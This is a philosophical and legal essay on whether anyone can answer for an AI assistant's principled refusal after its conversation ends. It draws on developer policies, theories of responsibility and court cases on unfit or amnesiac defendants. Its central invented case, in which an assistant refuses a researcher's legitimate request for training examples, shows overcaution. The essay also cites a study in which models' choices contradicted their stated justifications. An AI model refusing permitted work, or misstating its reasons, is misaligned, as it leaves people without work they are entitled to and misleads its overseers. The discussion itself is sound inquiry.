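# Who can answer for an AI's refusal once the conversation is over

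## Background: a refusal whose author is gone

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. They do most of what people ask and decline the rest. Many refusals follow a rule, such as the one against explaining how to build a bomb. Others are made on principle, and the assistant replies that it will not do the work because it judges the work wrong. A person who refuses on principle can usually explain the refusal later, to whoever made the request or to a superior. But an assistant often carries nothing from one conversation into the next, so anyone who wants its refusal explained or defended afterwards must first find out who, if anyone, can do so.

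In an invented case, a university researcher is training a small model to process expense claims, but in trials it reports suspected wrongdoing far too often. It flagged a duplicated taxi receipt as fraud and drafted a letter to the auditors. To correct this, the researcher asks an AI assistant to write several hundred example conversations in which a model notices something suspicious and carries on with its task. A software company sells this assistant to universities and rents the underlying model from the AI company that trained it. The assistant replies in two sentences that it will not write the examples and that it objects on principle to making a future model more likely to stay silent about wrongdoing. The researcher, busy and a little annoyed, closes the conversation. Three weeks later the project is behind schedule and the head of the laboratory wants to know why. The researcher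 has saved a copy of the exchange but doesn't know whom to ask about it.

### What is left when the conversation closes

The word "assistant" covers several things that come apart at this point. A model version is one fixed set of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a given text. From one version a company can run any number of conversations at once. An instance is one running conversation of a model, with its own text to work from and nothing carried over from other conversations. The refusal came from an instance. On the same afternoon other instances of the same version were presumably drafting emails and fixing code, without any trace of the researcher's request. (Which of these a user is really talking to is a matter of dispute, and it becomes pressing once a later instance offers to answer.)

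In this report, the developer is the AI company that trained the model, and the deployer is the software company that used it in a product. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls deployers "operators". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, uses "developer" for customers who build on those models. Those customers are deployers in this report.

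When the researcher closed the conversation, the computation behind it stopped. A language model produces each piece of text by computing a very large number of intermediate values from the text so far, and the system eventually discards those values. Running a model does not change its parameters either, so the version kept no memory of having refused.

The parameters last as long as the developer keeps them. Anthropic has committed to preserving those of the models it retires, according to *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A transcript may also survive in the deployer's or developer's logs, or in the researcher's own files. The researcher's copy is probably the least complete. It lacks any hidden instructions the deployer placed at the start of the conversation. It may also lack the model's reasoning, since some of OpenAI's models work through a problem in hidden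 text before they reply, and users see at most a summary. If the instance worked out its objection in writing, the researcher may never have seen that text.

A researcher who has the transcript can ask the question again in two ways. One is in a reopened conversation, which continues the saved conversation from where it stopped, with its full text restored. The other is with a fresh instance, a new conversation with the same or another model, which has no record of the refusal unless someone shows it the transcript. The restoration can fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process. The product then cuts the text, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Deployers can also submit "assistant" messages that no assistant wrote, so a model cannot tell from the text alone whether a refusal in it ever took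 place.

Some products carry memory between conversations. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) cites an example from OpenAI's guidance in which a user confides a pregnancy to ChatGPT in one conversation, and ChatGPT must leave it out of a message it writes in another. The refusals discussed here are those where no memory carried over.

### What developers have published about refusing

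The researcher might begin with the developer's published rules, hoping they explain the refusal. Two large developers have published such rules, and the two sets differ in a way that affects who can answer for a refusal.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, a document of more than 20,000 words on the values and conduct it wants from the model. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes it as a crucial part of training whose content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Under the constitution, a model that will not do a task should act as a transparent conscientious objector. It may decline, but it must be open about declining and must not present deliberately weakened work as its best. It does not always need to give its reasons. Human objectors to military service, from whom the phrase comes, have often had to explain their grounds to a board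 or tribunal, but the instance in the researcher's case had no such hearing ahead of it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor now on Anthropic's staff, points out that Claude can refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical. He quotes the constitution's comparison with a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. The constitution ranks those who may instruct the model, with Anthropic first, then operators, then users, but a high rank gives an instruction more weight without guaranteeing that the model will comply.

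How much the researcher can learn from the constitution depends on the kind of refusal. Rozenshtein counts seven absolute prohibitions, among them helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and at least fourteen values that the model must weigh against one another, listed "in no particular order". A refusal under one of the seven prohibitions needs little further explanation. The researcher's request probably falls outside them, though one forbids undermining the oversight of AI systems, and someone could argue that a model trained to keep quiet is harder to oversee. The constitution also addresses a similar case. If asked for training data that could produce a harmful model, Claude may comply, decline or ask for clarification, but it may not secretly corrupt the data. An instance that wrote the examples would have been as faithful to the constitution as the one that refused. The researcher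 can therefore establish from the constitution that the refusal was permissible, but not why this instance refused. The refusal may even have been a training error rather than a choice, since Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should obey by default. It follows a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI's fixed rules, through its deployers, to its users, and it should never refuse a request unless that ranking requires it. When it cannot carry out an instruction, it should say so explicitly. The Spec's sample refusals vary in how much they explain. In one, the assistant tells a user that it cannot give the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb because they could cause real-world harm. In another, it apologises and says it cannot help when asked how to multiply a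 tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI comments that a hard refusal suits malicious intent.

Other provisions limit what a user can learn by asking the assistant. It must not reveal its hidden reasoning, OpenAI's unpublished policies or the deployer's private instructions, and when a user probes for confidential instructions, it should neither confirm nor deny that they exist. It should also generally refuse to argue about how higher-ranking instructions apply to what it is doing. The obvious motive is that people try to talk models out of their rules, but a user with an honest objection also loses the most natural way to get an answer, even while the conversation is still open.

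OpenAI commits to giving users of its consumer products transparency into "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", mainly through the Spec itself. The published Spec gives users the general reason for a rule in advance, but they must work out for themselves how it applied to their case. However, when local law forces the assistant to leave out more than the Spec would, the assistant must state in each reply what type of information it removed and why.

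OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models now need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", which brings the company slightly closer to Anthropic's approach. The older provisions are still a fair guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally the same and the "red-line principles", which included the promise of transparency, unchanged. Honesty and transparency are now among the Spec's five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes them as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. One new section bears more directly on refusals. Mowshowitz reports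 that it requires the model to make its actions legible and to flag any disagreement it has with decisions made. An assistant that refused the researcher out of disagreement would arguably have to voice that disagreement, which is more than admitting to the refusal but much less than defending it.

The difference between the two companies matters to someone looking for an answer. If an assistant refuses only when a rule requires it, the researcher can ask for the rule and dispute it with the people who wrote it. If the assistant may refuse because of how it weighs values itself, there may be no rule to ask for, and perhaps nobody wrote down how it weighed them.

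### What it would mean to answer

Philosophers dispute how many kinds of responsibility there are, but three are enough to distinguish what the researcher might want. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses that agent's character or values. The refusal would be attributable to the assistant if it came from a settled concern about silence in the face of wrongdoing, but not if the word "wrongdoing" had merely triggered a crude filter. An agent is answerable for an act when it makes sense to ask that agent to justify it. A researcher who asks "Why was this wrong, when my model is reporting taxi receipts?" is treating the refuser as answerable. An agent is accountable for an act when others may blame or sanction it for breaking an obligation to others. If the researcher wants an apology or compensation for the three weeks, they are holding somebody accountable and must be able to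 name the obligation that the refusal broke.

This leaves open whether a language model is a moral agent, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. If it is, the refusal may have been the instance's own act, and the researcher's difficulty is that the instance is gone. If it is not, the instance could never have answered for the refusal, and the researcher's question is one for the people who trained and deployed the model. Whether a model is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, is a separate question, since a newborn child is a moral patient but isn't responsible for anything. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude is a moral patient.

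### Why the refusal calls for an answer, and from whom

One could argue that nobody owes the researcher anything. Another assistant might write the examples tomorrow, and Anthropic's constitution, at least, allows a model to refuse without giving reasons. A user who loses just as much time to a server failure asks only that someone fix the server.

Unlike a failed server, the instance criticized the request, refusing it on the ground that one ought not to do such work. The researcher may dispute that criticism, with some support from OpenAI's published policy. The 2025 Model Spec bars OpenAI's assistant from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI itself decides, after human review, whether to refer a serious threat to law enforcement. A researcher who wants a model to report people less often is asking for something close to what a leading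 developer had already published as its policy.

The instance may have had a good reply to this, which is that several hundred examples of silence might teach the small model to ignore embezzlement as well as taxi receipts. If the researcher had heard that three weeks ago, they could easily have asked for examples in which the model raises its suspicion with the person who submitted the claim and not with the auditors. Or the instance may have misread the request, in which case someone should correct the assistant before it refuses the next researcher. Without an answer, the researcher cannot tell which happened. The instance was allowed to withhold its reasons during the conversation, but someone else may still have a duty to give reasons afterwards.

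The researcher could turn to a later instance, the model version, the developer or the deployer. A later instance, whether in the reopened conversation or a new one, is available within seconds and will discuss the refusal fluently, but that doesn't prove it knows why the refusal happened. The earlier and later instances share the model version, which still exists, but people can question it only by running another instance. The developer has staff, an address and a legal identity, and it shaped the model's readiness to refuse, although quite possibly nobody there has read the researcher's request. The deployer is the software company that sold the university the assistant, and a line in its hidden instructions may have prompted the refusal.

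## Decide which kind of responsibility is in question

The head of the laboratory reads the saved exchange, calls the assistant preachy, asks why it refused, and says someone should pay for the lost three weeks. Angry people mix such complaints together, but settling one can leave the others unresolved. The software company could refund a year's subscription, for example, without anybody learning why the assistant refused. Some philosophers would classify these as complaints about attributability, answerability and accountability, respectively. Others deny that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

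### From two kinds to three

In 1990 Susan Wolf criticized theories that hold people responsible for whatever expresses their "real self", roughly the values they act on and endorse. As Shoemaker (2020) recounts in *Responsibility*, Wolf thought that criticizing people on this basis alone was like criticizing a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes. The axle causes the noise, but nobody blames the axle in any deeper sense. A person whose values came from a traumatic childhood might cause bad actions in much the same way. Wolf thought serious blame required that the person had been able to form better values.

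Gary Watson answered her in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). He agreed that responsibility involves more than tracing an act to someone's values, but he denied that the tracing is superficial, since it shows where a person stands on things that matter. Carlsson, in *Shame and Attributability*, repeats Watson's example of a colleague who fails to return a book. One can call this shoddy, and mean it as a criticism of the colleague, without thinking that the colleague deserves harsh treatment. This criticism holds the colleague responsible in the sense of attributability. Accountability, as Levy explains Watson's account in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, depends on whether a sanction would be fair, and fairness may require things that attributability does not, such as control over the act.

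Carlsson thinks this explanation of the need for control is slightly wrong. Resentment often does no harm, because people keep it to themselves or the person they resent doesn't care. But guilt always hurts, and he argues that nobody deserves that hurt for something outside their control. In his view, someone is blameworthy in the accountability sense only if they deserve to feel guilty, which would presumably rule out anything that cannot feel guilt.

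T. M. Scanlon took a different view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He tied responsibility to attitudes that depend on a person's judgement about reasons and that ought to change when the judgement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* places him among the "attributionists", who hold that an agent is open to blame whenever an act reflects the agent's judgements in this way. On this view, neither a bad upbringing nor a lack of control excuses the agent. If language models were moral agents, Wolf might excuse a model because its dispositions come from training that others designed, but Scanlon would not.

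Scanlon has since changed some of his views. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), he still denies that blame requires control, but he no longer sees any point in arguing over what blame really is and would examine the conditions for each moral reaction separately. He also distinguishes all such reactions from what he calls substantive responsibility, which is at stake when someone gives consent or takes on an obligation. This kind may also apply to the laboratory. If the university accepted terms under which the assistant may decline work, it may have to bear the consequences of the delay, whoever was right about the training examples.

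David Shoemaker distinguished three kinds of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he objected that Scanlon and his followers had treated attributability and answerability as the same thing and overlooked the importance of accountability. He developed the full theory in *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015). It starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 observation that when people resent or thank one another, they are responding to "quality of will", the goodwill, malice or indifference that an act reveals. If a stranger steps on my foot, my resentment depends on whether it was an accident. Shoemaker adds that "will" covers three different things, each of which calls for its own capacity and its own emotions.

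Attributability concerns the quality of someone's character, so it requires that they have one. Shoemaker takes character to consist of cares (emotional dispositions) and commitments (stances about what is worthwhile). The fitting responses are admiration and disdain.

Answerability concerns the quality of someone's judgement. People respond to their own judgement mainly with pride or regret, and to other people's mainly with approval or disapproval. To be answerable, an agent must be able to govern what it does by judging the worth of reasons. Talbert (2016), in a review of the book, shows that this is demanding, because the agent must be able to say why it did something instead of not doing it, and so must be able to see the considerations against doing it as reasons too. By this standard, "silence about wrongdoing is harmful" is only half an answer to the researcher, because it doesn't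 explain why refusing was better than asking what the examples were for, an option that Anthropic's constitution, for one, leaves open.

Accountability concerns the quality of someone's regard for others, which people respond to with anger or gratitude. It requires empathy, meaning the ability to treat another person's point of view as a source of reasons or to feel what that person feels. This kind of anger includes a demand that the offender take in what they have done, so it has no point when the offender cannot do that. In 2011 Shoemaker tied accountability to breaking the demands that define a relationship. His later account also covers slights, including those that wrong nobody.

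Shoemaker holds that none of the three kinds of responsibility requires either of the others, and he supports this with examples of people who have some of the relevant capacities but lack others. In his view, psychopaths can deserve disdain for their cruel characters, but they are so poor at seeing other people's interests as reasons that they are not answerable for ignoring them. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor judge of what to do but fully able to feel what they have done to someone, and so be accountable without being answerable. Talbert doubts the psychopath example. He argues that when we call people cruel, we disapprove of them partly because of the judgements they are inclined to make. If so, disdain for someone's character is hard to separate from disapproval of their judgements.

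### Smith's case for a single kind

Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it, and such a demand makes sense only where the thing reflects one's own evaluation of reasons. Someone who asks "Why did you lie to me?" wants a justifying reason, meaning what the liar took to count in favour of lying. Nobody can justify their height, so someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking what caused it. If a trait can be explained but could never be justified, Smith does not count it as a matter of responsibility. For her, accountability is just answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to others.

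Smith begins with irrationality. A man is afraid of spiders but sincerely believes that they are not dangerous. Shoemaker had argued that he is answerable for the fear and for the belief, but not for the irrationality of having both, since nobody judges it worthwhile to hold conflicting attitudes. Yet people do criticize him for being irrational, so he seems to be responsible for something he is not answerable for. Smith replies that the irrationality is not a third thing to be responsible for, beyond the fear and the belief. Similarly, someone who is responsible for feeling contempt towards people of another race, and for refusing to hire them, is not additionally responsible for being racist. Shoemaker challenged the comparison because contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas the fear and the belief might each be harmless alone. Smith answers that one of the two must be mistaken, even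 if we cannot tell which. I don't think this fully solves the puzzle, but her main point stands, because the man does have something to reconsider.

Her second target is the case of a serial killer's mother, who judges her son to be a worthless human being but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker held that her care shows who she is but rests on no reasons, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. Smith suspects that it does rest on reasons, namely the years the two have spent together. A woman who gave the boy up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel the same way, and people usually have something to say when asked about their deepest attachments. Shoemaker had anticipated this and replied that a shared history probably explains such care without justifying it. Smith admits a stalemate here, because she sees no way to prove that all emotional commitments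 rest on judgements, or that some do not, and knows of no convincing experiment that would settle it.

Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, tries to help her with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a petty thief. Asked why he stole, the thief says "I just felt like it". He has no justification, but he accepts that the question applies to him, as he would not if someone asked him to justify a sneeze. For Hubbs, to be answerable is to be responsible for either defending what one did or disavowing it, and the thief can still disavow the theft by conceding that it was wrong. The mother does something similar when she says that she ought not to care for her son. Having no answer therefore does not by itself release anyone from the question. This does not show that the mother's care contains a judgement, so the stalemate remains. Hubbs's point is still useful to the researcher because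 it means that "the refusal was a mistake" can be a complete answer.

Smith's objection to Shoemaker's definition is stronger than her argument about the mother. In 2011, Shoemaker counted a feature as attributable to a person if it is central to their motivation and explains their attitudes and conduct in moral matters. Smith objects that obsessive-compulsive disorder fits this description, yet hardly anyone thinks people are responsible for having it. We also don't call a woman cowardly if she stays at home because she is terrified of contamination. If Joe never visits an injured friend in hospital, we may call him a jerk, but we take it back when we learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. Smith concludes that words like "cowardly" presuppose answerability.

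The objection succeeds against the 2011 definition. It is weaker against the book, where, according to Talbert, Shoemaker excludes behaviour that is merely compulsive and does not reflect what the person cares about. Smith also concedes in a footnote that her own view faces a similar difficulty, since the woman's fear does seem to reflect a mistaken judgement about contamination. She sketches a reply and leaves the details for later.

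The last two examples concern a married couple, George and Martha. In Anniversary, George gives Martha carnations every year, although they are her least favourite flowers and she has dropped increasingly heavy hints. She gives up hoping and is quietly disappointed. In Cheating, Martha discovers that George has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took George to be merely answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith sees the same kind of responsibility in both, for failures of very different seriousness. To show this, she changes the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper and tells George that she simply doesn't like carnations. George has done the same thing in both versions, so it would be odd if her outburst had changed the kind of responsibility he bears.

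This is a convincing reading of the two stories. But George is a capable adult in both, so we can't use them to test the claim in Shoemaker's book that answerability and accountability depend on different capacities. Testing that claim requires people who have one capacity and lack the other, like the adult with an intellectual disability, and Shoemaker's case is stronger there.

### Both views applied to the refusal

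Suppose the refusal did come from a settled concern about silence in the face of wrongdoing, which the researcher would have to check, but nobody can now say why this concern outweighed the trouble with the taxi receipts. On Shoemaker's theory, the refusal can still show the model's character. The researcher may find the assistant sanctimonious and the university's auditors may admire it, without either waiting for a justification. The laboratory could also reasonably act on its opinion and use a different assistant for this sort of work.

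Smith would say that someone who calls the assistant "preachy" is already demanding a justification, because they mean that it gave its own scruples too much weight against a researcher's legitimate work. This criticizes a judgement, which could in principle be defended even if, as she notes in passing, the one who made it no longer remembers the reasons. If training had left the model unable to write anything near the word "wrongdoing", there was no judgement, so the refusal could not be justified even in principle and is no one's responsibility. "Preachy" would then be as misplaced as "cowardly" was for the woman who fears contamination. The developer's decision to train the model that way would still need defending, but that is a separate act, which other people chose for other reasons.

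The two views therefore disagree mainly about refusals that are typical of a model but not based on judgement. They agree that if the researcher who asks "why did it refuse?" is owed anything, it is justifying reasons. The table follows Shoemaker's division because only that division keeps the complaints separate.

| Complaint | Kind of responsibility invoked | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
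| "It is preachy." | Attributability | Evidence that the refusal was, or was not, typical of the model. Smith would also want the judgement behind it defended or withdrawn. |
| "Why did it refuse?" | Answerability | The reasons for refusing instead of helping or asking a question, or an admission that they were not good enough. |
| "Someone should pay." | Accountability | An obligation that the refusal broke, someone who owed it, and an apology or compensation from them. |

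The middle complaint is ambiguous. A lab head writing a progress report may only want to know what caused the refusal, in which case a line in the deployer's hidden instructions would be a sufficient answer. The researcher who thinks the refusal was wrong will want more than that. The last complaint is the hardest to satisfy, because a developer that publicly permits its model to refuse has not obviously promised anyone that it won't. Whether the university has a legal claim is a separate question that depends on its contract.

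### If models lack the capacities

These distinctions may not matter if a language model has no character, judgement or regard for others. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that some philosophers think a system with a sufficiently complex functional organization could in principle be a moral agent. It also reports that sceptics reply that current systems lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they produce behaviour that accords with reasons without acting for those reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees with the sceptics about today's models, at least if moral competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Together, these cover nearly everything that Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility require.

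Keshet (2026) makes the sceptical case in detail in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and recognize the action as its own, as a person does when deliberately deceiving someone but not when causing harm during an epileptic seizure. Commitment in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the one who has them. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the system then picks one, often partly at random, so the same request can lead to different replies. He sees neither choice in this process nor endorsement of its result. He extends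 this view to models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

If Keshet is right, none of the three kinds of responsibility applies, because there are no commitments to make up a character, no weighing of reasons, and nobody to take up the researcher's point of view. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, offers some support for his view. It found that some models made choices that did not match the high-minded justifications they gave.

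His argument has weak points, however. He allows that meaning of the required kind might have a purely physical basis, so he needs some reason to deny that language models have it. He mostly argues that there is no evidence of it, which supports doubt better than it supports his flat conclusion that they lack it. He also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no sampling involved. That description is incomplete, because developers now train models further by letting them generate replies and rewarding the better ones. Keshet could answer that rewards do not give a model a point of view either. The dispute would then be about what a point of view is, which computer science alone will not settle.

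Shoemaker's division also leaves room for a partial answer. Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) draws on Watson and Shoemaker to argue that people might hold AI systems responsible in some ways and not in others. For instance, a model with stable dispositions and no empathy might be a fitting target for something like disdain but not for anger. Tigard admits that this differs from the robust responsibility of human beings, and a sceptic will ask whether it still counts as responsibility. Smith recognises only one kind of responsibility, so a partial answer isn't possible on that view. The model is responsible for the refusal if it can in principle be asked to justify it, and otherwise it is not responsible in any sense.

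Suppose the sceptics are right and nothing in the model qualifies. "It is preachy" then describes a product, as "noisy" might describe a car, and Wolf's remark about the axle applies fully. "Someone should pay" can only concern people and institutions, which Keshet holds wholly responsible for these systems. "Why did it refuse?" becomes two questions. The researcher can ask what caused the refusal, and can ask the people who built and deployed the assistant to justify selling one that refuses such requests. The researcher can also still ask whether refusing was right. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's output by moral standards, and anyone can argue for or against the refusal without having to answer for it.

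The wording of the refusal also matters, because a person who says "I object on principle" commits themselves to having a principle and can expect others to ask what it is. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we cannot assign such commitments to someone else by treating the chatbot as that person's proxy. So either chatbots do not really speak, and we are badly mistaken about their output, or we must broaden the notion of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear it. A sceptic will presumably choose the first option and say that nobody objected to the researcher's request. On this view, a product displayed the words of an objection, and the researcher can ask the companies behind it whether they are willing to adopt the objection.

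## Settle whether the refuser must still be there

Suppose the refusal expressed the instance's own judgement. That instance stopped running three weeks ago, so the researcher may doubt that it makes sense to call it answerable now. Smith addresses part of this doubt in a footnote, where she says that a demand for justification can make sense even if nobody is in a position to make it. On her view, the agent need not remember its reasons or have consciously considered them when it acted. It is enough that there were reasons and that it is "reasonable to expect the agent to defend them".

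On Smith's view, a woman who dropped a colleague from a project twenty years ago is still answerable for it, even if she has forgotten why and the colleague has died. But the woman is alive, and the footnote does not cover cases where the one who acted is gone. Those cases depend largely on what "expect" means. If it means "predict", nobody can reasonably expect a defence from a computation that has ended. If it means that a defence is fair to ask of whoever acted, the instance qualifies, because the researcher could fairly have asked it for one before closing the conversation. The second meaning suits Smith's theory better, since she cares whether a demand for justification would make sense, not whether it would succeed. People would then remain answerable for what they did even after they die.

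The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, treats responsibility as a relation in which one person must answer to another for something. A criminal defendant must therefore have been able to respond to the law's reasons against the act when committing it, and must be able to respond to the charge at trial. Responding to the charge requires understanding it as an accusation of wrongdoing and having some idea of what would count as an answer. Duff concludes that a court cannot justly convict someone who was fully responsible for a crime but has since become unfit for trial.

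The researcher can ask about the refusal without first showing that it was wrong. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Duff imagines someone who comes home to find their car badly damaged and a driver who admits hitting it. The owner will not blame the driver immediately, but will expect an explanation and may object if he walks off without giving one. The driver might say that he swerved to avoid a child, which would justify the damage, or that the steering failed in a car he had maintained properly, which would excuse it. Either way, he accepts that he caused the damage. If he says "it was Jones, not I", he denies that the question is his to answer. A later instance or a developer could similarly deny that the refusal is theirs to answer for.

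### When a defendant cannot answer

Criminal courts have long dealt with this problem, because defendants sometimes lose their sanity, their memory or their life between the act and the trial. Judges have had to decide which of these losses prevents a defendant from answering for the act, and what a court can still establish when the defendant can't answer. Much more is at stake in a murder trial, however, than in a dispute over training examples.

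English law bars the trial of a defendant who is unfit to plead. The tests come from the 1836 case *R v Pritchard*, which Brown (1960) quotes in *R. v. Podola*. The defendant must be able to enter a plea and have enough intellect to follow the proceedings, challenge jurors, understand the details of the evidence and make a proper defence. A person who was sane at the time of the alleged crime can become unfit through a later illness.

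The bar on trying unfit defendants applies even when guilt is certain. Duff (2023) points out in *What's so special about the criminal trial?* that the defendant may have confessed before falling ill, so the rule cannot only be a precaution against mistakes. The rule is also not needed to prevent the punishment of people who cannot understand it, since a court could convict them and impose no punishment. Duff finds a stronger reason in the censure that a conviction carries, because it is a travesty to censure someone who cannot understand the censure. But this reason only requires the accused to understand the verdict, and does not explain why they must be able to take part in the trial.

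His own explanation is that a trial calls a person to answer an accusation. A court that convicts someone asserts that they committed the crime and also that, faced with persuasive evidence, they failed to give an answer that cleared them. Someone who had no capacity or opportunity to answer has not failed to do so, and the second assertion would be unjustified even if the first were beyond doubt.

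Duff also regards answering as the accused's right, fundamental to their standing as a responsible agent. A court that denies a guilty person the chance to answer wrongs that person, even if no answer could have changed the verdict. The accused may also stay silent. Duff thinks citizens may have a civic duty to answer well-founded charges, but he opposes making it a legal duty, partly out of respect for people who object to the trial on principle.

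The instance gave two sentences of explanation, and the researcher closed the conversation without asking for more. The head of the laboratory can truthfully report that the assistant gave no fuller reasons, but cannot fairly add that it had none. That would be a bad inference even if the instance was not a moral agent and the remark wronged nobody. If it was a moral agent, the remark would also condemn it for failing to answer a question nobody asked.

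### Finding the facts without a verdict

When a defendant is unfit to stand trial, English courts use a substitute procedure under section 4A of the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity) Act 1964*. The trial stops, and a jury decides on the evidence whether the accused "did the act or made the omission charged". The court appoints someone to put the case for the defence. The jury acquits unless it is satisfied that the accused did the act or made the omission. A finding against the accused is not a conviction, but it allows the court to order hospital treatment or supervision, or to discharge the accused. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 2003 that the procedure does not decide a criminal charge and cannot lead to a penalty.

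In *Regina v. Antoine* (2000), the House of Lords settled how much such a jury may consider. Pierre Antoine, aged 16, had taken part in the killing of another boy by stopping him from leaving a room and hitting him. After psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, a jury found him unfit to plead. His lawyers wanted the next jury to consider whether his illness had diminished his responsibility, but the judges refused, holding that "the act" does not include the accused's state of mind. In the main opinion, Lord Hutton accepted that it would be unrealistic to make a jury work out the past intentions of someone too ill to stand trial.

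He allowed an exception for defences that rest on objective evidence. If a woman leaves a restaurant with somebody else's handbag, and a witness saw her put her own bag down beside it, a jury may conclude that she took the wrong one by mistake. Without such a witness, her lawyer cannot simply suggest she might have been mistaken and ask the prosecution to disprove it.

The researcher can already make the equivalent of a section 4A finding. The transcript shows that the assistant declined to write the examples and objected to making a future model more likely to stay silent about wrongdoing. It may also contain objective evidence of a further reason, such as a statement in the request that the small model would also screen payments to suppliers, where fraud is a serious risk. But if nothing in the text points to such a worry, anyone who says that the instance "was probably thinking of embezzlement"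 is in the position of the lawyer without a witness. The suggestion may be right, and may even be a good reason to refuse, but it is not yet evidence of why this instance refused.

### When the defendant has forgotten

Courts have been much less willing to stop a trial because the defendant has forgotten the events. Guenter Podola, on trial for the murder of a police officer in West London in July 1959, said that he remembered nothing before 17 July, the day after his arrest. According to The Press' *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959), the prosecution accused him of faking. His counsel compared his mind to a railway engine that had lost a carriage but could still run. A jury decided that the amnesia was not genuine, the trial went ahead, and the judge sentenced him to death.

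Podola was hanged after the Court of Criminal Appeal held that even a genuine loss of memory would not have made him unfit to stand trial. The court reasoned that a defendant is fit if he can plead and understand the case as it proceeds. Its example of an unfit defendant, quoted in *Unfitness to Plead, Insanity and the Mental Element in Crime*, was a deaf mute who could neither write nor use sign language. The prosecution had warned that if memory loss made defendants unfit, no court could try a drunk who remembered nothing or a motorist concussed in an accident.

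Brown thought the decision unjust. In his view an amnesiac, like a spectator, knows only what he sees and hears in court. The amnesiac may also have forgotten the one fact that would clear him. For example, the concussed motorist may have driven recklessly because a passenger was threatening him, and the passenger may have escaped unnoticed after the crash. Brown's objection is strong where only the defendant could have known about the defence, which is often true of a person's reasons for acting.

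American judges took this worry more seriously in *Wilson v. United States* (D.C. Circuit, 1968). One evening in October 1964, two men stole a car at gunpoint and robbed a pharmacy. Police chased the car until it hit a tree. One of the two men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He never recovered any memory of that evening, and the government conceded that his amnesia was real and permanent. After fourteen months in hospital he stood trial, and the judge convicted him.

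The appeal court held that amnesia does not automatically rule out a trial, but the trial judge must check afterwards whether it made the trial unfair. The judge should consider how far the defendant could testify and help his lawyer, whether other sources could fill in what he had forgotten, how much the prosecution helped with this, and how strong its case was. If there was a substantial possibility that he could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge should presume that he would have. The court sent the case back for these findings.

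The three appeal judges disagreed about how much the memory loss mattered. Judge Leventhal agreed to send the case back but thought the trial had been fair. Wilson's dead companion might conceivably have forced him to take part, but Leventhal did not think such a bare possibility should prevent a conviction. He added that when the evidence is clear, a conscientious person can accept blame even for a crime they do not remember. Judge Fahy, dissenting, thought Wilson had been "mentally absent" from the events, so trying him was much like trying a man who was not in the courtroom.

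Other American courts have also refused to treat amnesia as an automatic bar to trial. According to the judgment in *United States v. Swanson*, published by OpenJurist, every court to consider the question had done so. But not all of them require a second look after the trial. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* reports that the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, uses similar factors but declined to adopt Wilson's two-step procedure.

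The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) applied similar reasoning to punishment. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985 and was sentenced to death. After several strokes he developed dementia, and he said he could no longer remember the killing. The Court held that memory loss alone does not make an execution unconstitutional, but the prisoner must be able to rationally understand why the state wants to execute him. Dementia might destroy that understanding, particularly if he cannot retain what people tell him about the crime. The Court was not sure that the Alabama court had recognized this, so it returned the case for reconsideration.

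Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, observed that people can understand events they do not remember. If your mother told you that your school had sent you home on your first day for hitting a classmate, you would understand the story. The argument is convincing about punishment, because a prisoner needs only to understand a judgement that others have made. It doesn't apply to giving reasons, because you still couldn't say why you hit the classmate unless your mother knew that too.

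### Which defendant the instance resembles

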